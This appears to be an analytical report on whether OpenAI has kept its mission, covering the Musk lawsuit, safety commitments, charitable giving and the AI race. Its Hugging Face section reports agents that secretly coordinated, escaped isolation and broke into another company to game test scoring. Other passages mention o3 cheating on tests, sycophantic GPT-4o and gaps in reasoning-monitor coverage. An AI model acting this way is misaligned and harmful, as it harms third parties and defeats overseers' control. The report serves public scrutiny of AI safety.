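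Molo called the decision technical. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called it substantive and said it showed that Musk had held his claims back to use against a competitor. Savitt has a point, since the finding that the suit came too late undermines Musk's account that OpenAI changed without his knowledge. But a person can sue too late over a real wrong. The verdict also does not support Savitt's statement that OpenAI is a "mission-driven organization", because the jurors did not have to decide that.

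Musk said the next day that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Decoder (2026). He called the verdict a "calendar technicality". Because most of his claims had not been tried, he needed the judge's approval to appeal before the rest of the case was finished. As of early December 2026, no ruling on an appeal had been publicly reported.

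Musk would also have to persuade an appeals court to overturn a finding of fact, which such courts are reluctant to do. The judge said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Even if Musk won the appeal, another court would probably still have to decide whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose.

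## Has OpenAI put safety before commercial pressure?

OpenAI has made sacrifices for safety, most clearly in August 2026, when it slowed the training of its newest models. But it slowed training only after its AI agents had broken into another company's systems, and several of its earlier safety commitments had weakened as they became expensive. Safety decisions are a good test of the company's priorities because caution takes up chips and researchers' time and can mean months of lost sales.

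### The promise of 20% of compute

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under Sutskever and Jan Leike to find ways to control AI systems more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Chips were scarce and the research would produce nothing to sell, so keeping the promise would have been strong evidence that the mission came first.

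*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites people familiar with the team who said it never received that share. Quartz reports that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2% of compute, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety*.

OpenAI apparently never settled how to count the 20%. One person told Fortune that it could have meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. Even at 5% a year, a share of 1–2% was less than half of what OpenAI had promised, assuming that both percentages refer to the same stock of chips. The team existed for less than one of the four years, so in theory OpenAI could have caught up later, but it disbanded the team in May 2024.

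Most of this evidence comes from unnamed sources, but Leike also complained publicly that his team had struggled to get compute. OpenAI could argue that alignment work elsewhere in the company counts towards the pledge. Outsiders cannot check whether it does, and the pledge was valuable partly because it gave them a number to check. The pledge is one of the clearest cases of OpenAI failing to make a sacrifice it had promised.

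### Closed teams and departing researchers

The critics behind the *OpenAI Report Card* count four safety teams that OpenAI dissolved over roughly two years:

- **Superalignment, May 2024:** OpenAI folded it into broader research after Sutskever and Leike resigned, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Goldman (2024).
- **AGI Readiness, October 2024:** This team advised on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for AGI. It closed when its leader, Miles Brundage, left.
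- **Mission Alignment, February 2026:** Six people had spent 16 months trying to turn safety principles into daily practice, according to Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* (2026).
- **Preparedness, 2026:** This team tested models for dangerous abilities. The critics say OpenAI dissolved it just before the Hugging Face break-in.

By August 2024 nearly half of the staff working on AGI safety had left, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). OODA Loop reports that Leike explained his departure by writing that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its "core priorities for quite some time" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Brundage left because he wanted more independence and freedom to publish, and he thought that no frontier laboratory was ready for AGI.

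Rosie Campbell, another former safety employee, testified for Musk in 2026. She said a version of GPT-4 was released in India before a safety board had reviewed it. She did not think that model was very dangerous, but she wanted OpenAI to have reliable procedures before more powerful ones arrived. OpenAI's lawyers got her to say she considered OpenAI's approach to safety better than that of Musk's xAI, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*.

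OpenAI closed its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams, but other evidence weakens the claim that it abandoned safety research. Kolter, the chair of the Safety and Security Committee, testified in May 2026 that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI and that other teams had taken over some of the closed teams' research. OpenAI had also hired a new head of preparedness from Anthropic that February.

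But a separate team has a leader who can ask for chips and object if refused, as Leike did. Researchers spread across product and engineering groups may do equally good work but have less power to delay anything. The closures are therefore better evidence that safety staff lost influence than that OpenAI stopped caring about safety.

### Two sets of safety rules

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out when a model is safe enough to develop further or release. It defines levels of dangerous ability in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI research, the highest being "Critical", and requires stronger safeguards as a model reaches each level.

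In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's AI safety law and the European Union's code of practice. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. Not For Private Gain compared the two texts and found the newer one weaker on several points:

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
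|---|---|---|
| A model reaches a Critical level | OpenAI stops further development | Omits this commitment |
| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties on evaluations and safeguards | OpenAI "may" seek outside input |
| Internal safety advisers | They judge the threats, the thresholds and the safeguards | Omits this role |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Mostly not covered |

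OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework and its stricter promises in force. Most companies' lawyers would also want to promise less in a document that a state can enforce. Still, the difference between the two documents shows which practices OpenAI was willing to announce but not to risk a penalty over. The fine would hardly matter to a company with $35 billion in revenue, but an official finding that it had broken its own rules might.

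The stricter framework was also out of date by September 2026. In it, OpenAI had said it would review the text at least once a year, but the latest version was 17 months old and did not mention the new corporate structure or the committee's power to require safeguards. OpenAI had planned to write standards for Critical models before any model reached that level, but it was still preparing the update when it rated a model Critical.

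Competition may also have affected how OpenAI applied its rules. In 2025 the evaluation group METR had only a short time to test OpenAI's o3 model, and found that it often cheated on tests in sophisticated ways. TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time* cites a Financial Times report that some testers got less than a week to check a major release. OpenAI denied compromising on safety. That November, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described independent tests as a way to guard against blind spots, but tests offer limited protection when testers have too little time.

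### The committee's two delays

OpenAI's defenders can point to Kolter's sworn testimony that his committee twice "formally requested a delay of models" and met no resistance (Lopatto and Field, 2026). He said the committee's questions or requests for data had also delayed a model on many other occasions.

Altman left the committee in 2024, according to Fortune (2025), but the three members besides Kolter also sat on the company's board. It therefore matters that the committee used its power at all.

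The commercial effect of the delays is unclear because Kolter did not publicly identify the models or say when, why or for how long they were delayed. A delay could mean anything from two days waiting for test results to two months behind a rival. The lack of resistance could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has asked only for things they could easily give. A case in which the committee and the managers disagreed would be more informative.

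The push for at least one cautious release came from outside OpenAI. Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati report in *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model* that the administration asked the company to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 because of security concerns.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack computer systems. It had switched off some of their usual restrictions to measure their full ability. The models ran as agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, and were supposed to work separately and without open access to the internet. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They obtained private data and login credentials. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data.

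The attack followed about two months of warnings. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and, for 27 June, from Not For Private Gain:

- **12 May:** An agent leaves a message for other agents during a training run.
- **Late May:** An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** Staff link suspicious activity to the evaluation but advise that stopping it "was not required".
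- **4–8 July:** The agents' activity crashes an internal service. OpenAI closes some of the gaps, rebuilds the service and resumes the tests.
- **11–13 July:** The attack on Hugging Face reaches its height.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has broken in.
- **19–21 July:** An internal alert leads OpenAI to discover that its own models were responsible, and it says so publicly.

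OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signs. The leaders who handled the July crash did not know about the message board that one team had seen in May. This failure to pass on a warning is at least as worrying as the technical flaws, because OpenAI expects its models to become much more capable.

OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It already ran them on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. It later calculated that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

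Monitoring is expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that it uses roughly 20% as much compute as the work being monitored. OpenAI says it had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest. No public evidence shows that anyone left the monitors off to save money, and the tests were meant to help OpenAI decide what protection its models needed. The incident is strong evidence of poor safety management, but weaker evidence that managers knowingly put profit first.

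In its first statement on the attack, OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face with stopping it and said its own security team had discovered the activity. OpenAI did not mention that the discovery had taken more than a week, or the signs in May. A fuller account five weeks later still omitted the exact instructions OpenAI had given the agents, as Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

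OpenAI also let in outside investigators, which it was not obliged to do. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days working at the company, and their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), corrected part of OpenAI's first explanation. It found that most of the agents broke in to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scoring, not to steal the answers, as OpenAI had thought. However, OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at 7–13 July, which excludes the weeks when staff saw warnings and decided what to do about them.

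Little is known about what the Safety and Security Committee did. OpenAI said on 21 July that it was regularly briefing the committee on the new controls, and three days later that the committee was overseeing its review, according to Fortune (2026). It has not said whether the committee knew about the message board in May, heard about the crash in July or had any say in restarting the tests. The danger came from a model OpenAI never meant to release, so the committee's power to halt a release would not have helped if nobody told it about the problem.

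### What the slowdown cost

After the attack, OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible for it and moved staff to security and safety work. It paused one kind of training, reinforcement learning, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. Under a new OpenAI rule for serious alerts, staff must pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

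OpenAI wrote in its policy newsletter that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". It said the work had caused great cost and delay, but gave no figure. Since OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, two weeks of all its compute would cost roughly $1.9 billion. The paused training used only part of that, and OpenAI could have used some of the chips for other work, so the direct cost was probably much lower. Falling behind rivals may have cost more.

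OpenAI also had reason to slow its next model, Astra, which had played no part in the break-in. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking abilities. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, as its Preparedness Framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this perhaps the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically over concerns about hacking.

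This is the best evidence so far that OpenAI has given something up for safety. A written rule applied to a valuable product, and the company slowed down while it was trying to raise money. But the decision came weeks after an embarrassing failure, when releasing a stronger hacking model without new safeguards would have been reckless commercially as well as morally. Nobody can say whether OpenAI would have been as careful if Hugging Face had not noticed the attack.

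OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the safeguards it added before releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra:

- Training made the model refuse 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.
- Only a small group of testers would at first get its most advanced hacking abilities.
- Monitors would stop activity that the user might not have authorised, even though this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

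In a test modelled on the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into off-limits systems 56% of the time when its production safeguards were off, while Astra never did. OpenAI designed the test after the incident and trained Astra to stay within its instructions, so the result may not carry over to new situations.

OpenAI also tested how models reacted when an automated reviewer blocked one of their actions during office work, and Astra never tried to get round the block. Both results come from OpenAI's own tests. Even if they hold up in ordinary use, they are weak evidence that OpenAI put safety before sales, because customers also want agents that respect limits. A safeguard that makes a product less attractive would be better evidence, and Astra's interruptions and restricted access are modest examples.

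OpenAI also asked California to strengthen the state's AI safety law by requiring developers to monitor their models during training and testing. This goes beyond what OpenAI had offered in its Frontier Governance Framework three months earlier. A legal duty would also bind its competitors, so it would put OpenAI at less of a disadvantage than acting alone, but a company that only wanted to avoid constraints would not have asked for one.

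### Assessors with limited access

In September 2026, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge, Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- **Apollo Research** will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine human control and whether anyone would notice.
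- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and plans a further test of the company's monitoring.
- **Transluce** will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating.
- **Goodfire** will examine the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Some of the terms protect the assessors' independence. Apollo can publish its conclusions, and OpenAI can remove confidential details but not findings it merely dislikes. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the deal.

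But the access is much more limited than an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seemed free to talk to staff and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. It can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo proves it independently, though it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm.

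OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme and its choice of partners but concluded that it did not meet Altman's pledge. That seems right, because the four projects, as OpenAI describes them, cover models, training and monitoring. They could show whether a model misbehaves, but probably not whether a manager ignored a warning in order to meet a deadline. The best evidence of that would be staff members' internal messages and conversations with them.

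### Are other developers any different?

Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta lost control of models during tests in 2026, and the models got into other organisations' systems. OpenAI has also described failures at outside testing companies, including a wrongly configured test that gave models internet access.

Not For Private Gain still considers OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious. The Anthropic and Meta cases began with a contractor's mistakes, while OpenAI's agents found unknown flaws in its defences and coordinated on a large scale. The misconduct had also appeared during training, which risked training a model to repeat it. OpenAI's staff had seen signs early enough to prevent the attack.

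Some of that difference may be luck, since a developer with weaker models or easier tests might never have found out what its agents would do. Even so, similar failures at three companies suggest that the whole industry was testing powerful agents faster than it learned to contain them. This is evidence against the charge that OpenAI's leaders are unusually careless or greedy. It is weaker evidence against the charge that OpenAI's means no longer suit its purpose, because its founders chose a nonprofit so that it could resist the pressures that push companies to move too fast.

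## Do free access and charitable giving deliver benefit to all of humanity?

Free access and charitable giving both benefit many people. ChatGPT serves about one person in seven, nearly all for free, and the OpenAI Foundation has gone from granting a few million dollars a year to approving $1 billion. But a popular free product is weak evidence of a charitable purpose, and grants cannot replace control over how the company builds AGI.

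In *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (Beaty, 2026), Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, says that whether OpenAI's product serves humanity as the founders envisioned matters as much as the money it gives. By the standard that Ebrahim and colleagues set for businesses like OpenAI, the product should reach the people it is meant for, at a price they can afford, and leave them better off.

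### Who gets ChatGPT, and at what price

ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, about 15% of the world's population. In February 2026, it had just over 900 million weekly users, and OpenAI counted about 50 million subscribers, so around 94% of users paid nothing.

Free users get tighter limits than subscribers and less access to the best models. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI expanded free users' access to GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model it had just made cheaper. According to OpenAI, developers now pay $1.20 for a million tokens (word fragments) of Luna's output, which is roughly 750,000 English words. At that price, a 500-word answer costs less than a tenth of a cent. Free access to a small model is therefore cheap enough to last, but offering it is also not much of a sacrifice.

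Advertising pays for part of the free use of ChatGPT. In 2024 Altman called ads a "last resort" for OpenAI. Early in 2026 the company began showing them to Americans on the free plan and on its cheapest subscription. It promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers, that advertisers would not see conversations, and that no ads would appear beside sensitive subjects such as health and politics. Ads bring in $1 billion a year, which is less than a dollar per weekly user and about 2% of OpenAI's annualised revenue, so other customers and investors still cover most of the cost of free use. The bigger concern is that a company that sells advertising earns more when people spend longer with its product, whether or not the extra time benefits them.

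Large groups of people are still left out. About 2.2 billion people were offline in 2025, according to the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China or Russia, though people in China can use capable Chinese models instead. The OpenAI Foundation has started to work on some of these gaps. In September 2026, it announced projects on voice technology and on forecasts for smallholder farmers.

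### What people do with it, and what they gain

The largest study of ChatGPT's users is *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by economists at OpenAI and outside it, including Harvard's David Deming. They used automated classifiers to sort about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, so that no researcher had to read anyone's messages. The sample covered consumer accounts only. Their main findings were:

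- Practical guidance, looking up information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations.
- Tutoring and teaching accounted for about 10% of messages, programming for 4.2%, and relationships and personal reflection for 1.9%.
- The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70% in a year.
- By May 2025 use was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest.

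The last finding supports OpenAI's claim to be spreading AI widely, but growth is naturally faster where there are few users to begin with. The researchers also measured use as a share of people with internet access, which leaves out the poorest. OpenAI employees wrote much of the paper, although the data could hardly have come from anywhere else.

The study shows what people ask for, but not whether the answers improve their lives. Trials that measured results found that the benefit depends heavily on how a model is used. In a trial that OpenAI helped run, Korom and colleagues (2025) tested an assistant built on an OpenAI model over nearly 40,000 patient visits at 15 Nairobi clinics. Clinicians who had the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, but there was no clear difference in how patients recovered.

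Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 as a maths practice aid with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students. Students given an ordinary chat version did 48% better on the practice problems than students who never had GPT-4, but 17% worse when they later sat an exam without it. A version designed to give hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. Most students who use ChatGPT at home choose whether to ask for a hint or the answer.

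More recent evidence is weaker. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that six months after signing up, people send about 50% more messages a day and use ChatGPT for about twice as many kinds of work. That suggests they find it useful, but the figures may leave out people who stopped using ChatGPT within six months, and heavier use could come from either learning or dependence. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) reports that, with AI handling back-office work, the Rural Opportunity Institute, a North Carolina charity the Foundation supports, helped partner schools triple the number of students receiving mental health services. This is a single success story chosen by a funder, so it cannot show what the typical user gains.

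### Lawsuits over deaths and psychological harm

Some families say ChatGPT contributed to a relative's death. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to seek help. Seven more suits followed in California that November, four over suicides and three by people who say ChatGPT brought on delusions or other crises. In June 2026 Florida's attorney general filed what the office called the first lawsuit by a state against OpenAI, accusing the company and Altman of deceptive practices and of harming Floridians.

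OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that in a given week about 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users at the time, that was about 1.2 million people, so even small design choices could affect many people at risk. The figure does not measure harm caused by ChatGPT, since many people have such thoughts without ever using it, and a good response may help some users. OpenAI said at the time that an updated model gave unsatisfactory answers in such conversations 65% to 80% less often.

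One of those design choices, an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, bears directly on the charge of drift. The update made what was then ChatGPT's main model flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI later explained that it had given more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it had released the update because users in trials liked it, even though some of its expert testers felt that something was slightly off. Nothing in that account suggests that anyone meant to hurt users, but OpenAI had treated popularity as a measure of benefit, a mistake one would expect of a company that competes for users' attention.

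Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI has since added parental controls, in September 2025, and a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, in August 2026, but that child-safety experts doubt these protections are enough. The courts will decide whether OpenAI is liable, but a mission to benefit all of humanity sets a higher standard than avoiding liability. OpenAI has published far more about how many people use ChatGPT than about how many benefit from it.

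### Could any popular company say the same?

Google's search engine and Meta's WhatsApp also reach billions of people for free, and few people take that as proof that their owners are pursuing a charitable mission. Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, makes similar claims of public benefit, though no charity controls it. In its first public benefit report, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its model Claude had helped the World Health Organization's Africa office cut the time it needs for an Ebola situation report from as much as a day to under an hour, and had helped a team in Burkina Faso spot a surge of 25,000 pneumonia cases in clinic registers.

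OpenAI's defenders can answer that a benefit still counts when other companies provide it too. That is a good reply to the claim that OpenAI does no good, but a weak one to the charge that it now aims at growth, because a company that cared only about growth would also give away a basic product, cut prices when its costs fell and show ads to people who would not subscribe.

Better evidence would be service that a purely commercial rival would not offer. Advertisers pay much less to reach a user in Malawi than one in Michigan, so giving both the same free service would subsidize the user in Malawi. OpenAI may well be doing this already, since use of its products has grown quickly in poor countries. It could strengthen its case considerably by publishing which models and limits free users get in each country and what it costs to serve them.

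### What the Foundation has given

The nonprofit's own activity shrank after OpenAI created its for-profit arm. Its listed expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, Beaty reports. Most of that drop reflects the research moving into the new company. But the nonprofit did not become a large donor either, making $7.6 million in grants in 2024.

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the Foundation committed $25 billion but set no deadline. The following March, Taylor (2026) wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year. It had granted about $41 million in 2025. By early December 2026, it had approved $1 billion over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on The New York Times. The Foundation therefore met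 its target for commitments nearly four months early, but had not yet met it for payments.

Its main announcements in 2026 were:

- **Health:** Trefethen, in *AI for Alzheimer’s*, announced more than $100 million for research at six institutions. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, added more than $125 million for open scientific datasets.
- **Jobs and the economy:** Siddarth and Zaremba, in *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, committed an initial $250 million to grants, partnerships and the Foundation's own work.
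- **AI resilience:** OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba now runs this programme. Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, said the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and AI's effects on young people.
- **Communities:** The People-First AI Fund gave $50 million to 163 American nonprofits in October. Earlier in the year it had awarded the last $9.5 million of its 2025 round, according to OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*.

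These come to about $665 million. Some of the projects are of a kind that markets neglect. One health grantee, CTD Commons, will try to acquire the regulatory files of abandoned drugs and publish them, so later researchers can learn from failures that companies normally keep secret. Another, OpenADMET, is building open data to help predict how the body absorbs and distributes a drug. Problems with absorption and distribution are a common reason drug candidates fail. Mahajan and Trefethen argue that no single institution has enough incentive to pay for such data. If the work succeeds, people who never use an OpenAI product could benefit.

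Nonprofits that receive money from the People-First fund may spend it as they like and use any company's AI, or none, so the grants are not simply a way of finding customers. But the fund supports only American groups, which fits awkwardly with a mission to benefit all of humanity.

Critics also question whether the Foundation is paying for things the company should fund. In June 2026 it became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Not For Private Gain points out that Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appear to have contributed from their company budgets. If OpenAI's business would otherwise have paid, the Foundation's gift saved shareholders money and added nothing for the public.

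### One billion dollars out of $167 billion

The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and ended it as the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) reports that the Foundation's tax filing for the year puts its holdings at $167 billion: $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares. The rights appear to be the Foundation's long-dated warrant, so it cannot spend that part soon.

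Private foundations in the United States must generally spend about 5% of their investment assets on charity each year or pay a penalty tax. The table compares the $1 billion plan with that 5% rate. The last row is an estimate based on the November 2026 valuation. It assumes that all the money OpenAI raised in March and November bought new shares and so diluted the Foundation's stake.

| Value of the Foundation's holdings | $1 billion as a share | What 5% would be |
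|---|---|---|
| $140.2 billion (equity only, end of 2025) | 0.7% | $7.0 billion |
| $167 billion (with share rights, end of 2025) | 0.6% | $8.4 billion |
| About $276 billion (equity only, November 2026) | 0.4% | $13.8 billion |

On any of these values, the plan falls far short of the yardstick. But the rule does not bind the OpenAI Foundation, because US tax law does not class it as a private foundation. Even a private foundation may leave assets it uses directly for its charitable purpose out of the calculation. OpenAI could argue that the Foundation's shares qualify, because the Foundation holds them to keep AGI development on course and not just to earn income.

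That argument works only if the Foundation uses its position to steer the company. If the Foundation is mainly a "grantmaking organization", as Taylor testified, then the shares are an endowment, and it is fair to ask why the Foundation gives away so little of it.

A better defence for OpenAI is that the Foundation's wealth is hard to turn into cash. OpenAI's shares do not trade on a public market, so the Foundation has to find private buyers, borrow against the shares or wait for a listing. Private buyers do exist, and in October 2025 they bought about $6.6 billion of shares from current and former employees. But an $8 billion sale by the Foundation would compete for investors with OpenAI's own fundraising, which has already fallen short of its target. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, which gives them a reason to hold back that an independent charity's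 directors would not have.

Waiting has also increased how much the Foundation can give. By the same estimate, its stake has roughly doubled in value since the restructuring, so the shares it kept could now pay for twice as much research. Spending well at this scale also requires staff. The Gates Foundation, which has around 2,000 employees, budgeted $9 billion for 2026. In August 2026, the OpenAI Foundation described its team as "still small" and was hiring for more than 20 roles.

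These are good reasons not to spend $8 billion in the first year, but weaker reasons to stay near $1 billion a year, which would stretch the $25 billion commitment over 25 years. That pace is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's argument that the restructuring would give the nonprofit money before AGI arrives. If Altman is even roughly right about how close AGI is, most of the money will arrive after the period when OpenAI said it would matter most. Not For Private Gain finds the slow pace surprising for the same reason.

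### Using, receiving and sharing control

People can benefit from OpenAI's technology by using it, receiving help from its profits, or sharing in owning and directing it. OpenAI's leaders speak of benefit to humanity without distinguishing among the three, but the early documents treated them differently.

The benefit OpenAI promised most clearly was use of its technology, which its 2015 certificate of incorporation committed it to distribute and, when applicable, open-source. Free access to ChatGPT fulfills a good part of that promise. But ChatGPT is a service, so OpenAI can change it or withdraw it, while it could never withdraw code it had published.

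Neither the certificate nor the Charter mentions grants for Alzheimer's research or local journalism. The certificate did mention funding research, but into AI. Charitable giving became important to OpenAI's account of its mission only once the company had assets to give away. That does not make the giving illegitimate, because curing diseases plainly benefits people, but it does not fulfil a founding promise.

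The founding texts said little about public ownership, but in the Charter OpenAI promised not to concentrate power unduly. Altman had gone further in 2016, when he told The New Yorker that OpenAI was planning a way for "wide swaths of the world" to elect representatives to a new governance board, but no such board exists. In 2025 OpenAI convened a commission, including the labour leader Dolores Huerta, to advise on its charitable work. The commission recommended giving the nonprofit much more money and consulting communities widely, but its advice was not binding.

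The Foundation holds its stake in OpenAI for humanity's benefit, and at the end of 2025 that stake was worth about $20 per person alive. But no member of the public can vote those shares, collect a dividend from them or sue over how the directors use them. OpenAI has also reportedly proposed that AI companies each give the US government 5% of their equity. That would give only Americans a share, and Not For Private Gain warns that OpenAI has not ruled out taking its 5% from the Foundation's holdings.

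### Can grants make up for weaker control?

Zaremba makes the best case that free access and charitable giving can benefit all of humanity. He writes that OpenAI's early team believed that benefiting society depended mainly on making AI systems do what people intend, but now thinks that is only part of the problem. Electricity became safe through better generators, but also through insulated wiring, independent testing laboratories and national codes, and no single electricity company could have supplied all of these. If AI is similar, a charity with billions to spend on biosecurity and outside testing may do more good than one that can only veto one company's products.

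The Foundation's charitable giving supports a serious argument that OpenAI has adapted to its mission. The old nonprofit had sweeping powers that it could not enforce, and it gave away very little. Trading some of that authority for money could leave humanity better off, provided the Foundation gives independently and directs the money to areas where control would have mattered.

The $130 million announced so far for AI resilience is small for that purpose, about what OpenAI spends on compute in a day. Keeping testers independent is even harder than funding them adequately. Zaremba's own example is Underwriters Laboratories, the American body that tests electrical products. Its early backers included fire insurers, which lost money whenever bad wiring burned down a building. By contrast, nearly all of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares, so it loses money if testers it funds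 find a flaw that delays a major product. The Foundation says it operates independently of the company, although their boards overlap. It could reduce this conflict of interest by endowing testing bodies outright, so that they would never need another grant.

Even generous and independent funding for outside groups cannot control some decisions made inside OpenAI. For example, no grant could have switched on the monitors that OpenAI left off before the attack on Hugging Face. Someone with authority inside the company had to order it, and the Foundation's remaining power over safety is valuable because it can, in principle, compel such an order.

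## Did OpenAI speed up the race it was founded to restrain?

OpenAI almost certainly sped up the race to build advanced AI, above all by releasing ChatGPT in November 2022. Google and others already had most of the technology, so the race would probably have started within a year or two anyway. In 2018 OpenAI promised to stop competing if a responsible rival came close to AGI first. It has never acted on that promise, and it now asks for limits that would apply to every developer at once.

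### Two different fears

The founders' first fear was that Google would win. In May 2015, Altman emailed Musk that someone other than Google should build AI first, and proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world. Musk sounds more anxious in the messages collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. In February 2016, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that OpenAI would "get whipped by Deepmind" unless it hired the best people. In 2017, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk they shared his worry that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, "could create an AGI dictatorship", according to a trial exhibit listed by Tech Emails.

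OpenAI and DeepMind were competing for staff from the first day. As OpenAI prepared to announce itself in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's recruits "massive counteroffers". The day after the launch, OpenAI raised the pay of each member of the founding team by $100,000. Three weeks earlier, Brockman had told Musk he hoped OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group and turn the conversation towards humanity winning.

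The second fear appears in the 2018 Charter, where OpenAI worried about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". The two fears call for different remedies, because a new competitor makes it less likely that Google will control AGI alone but also gives every developer one more rival to beat. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled this problem mathematically in 2013. Each team in their model can move faster by taking fewer precautions, and the first to finish wins. Adding teams to the model, or making them more hostile to one another, can raise the chance of disaster.

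Brockman gave the founders' answer in 2016, when he wrote that many AI agents of similar ability could keep any one bad actor in check. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* still argues that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. By that standard OpenAI has partly succeeded, since Google now has several rivals at the frontier. But the competition also made the race faster, which was foreseeable.

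### How OpenAI sped up its rivals

OpenAI first helped other developers by showing that scaling up language models worked. In January 2020 its researchers reported that these models improve predictably as developers add data, compute and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). That May they described GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. Over the next two years Huawei, the South Korean company Naver, DeepMind and Google announced larger ones. OpenAI had published enough for them to follow, so the early openness that its critics miss also sped up the race.

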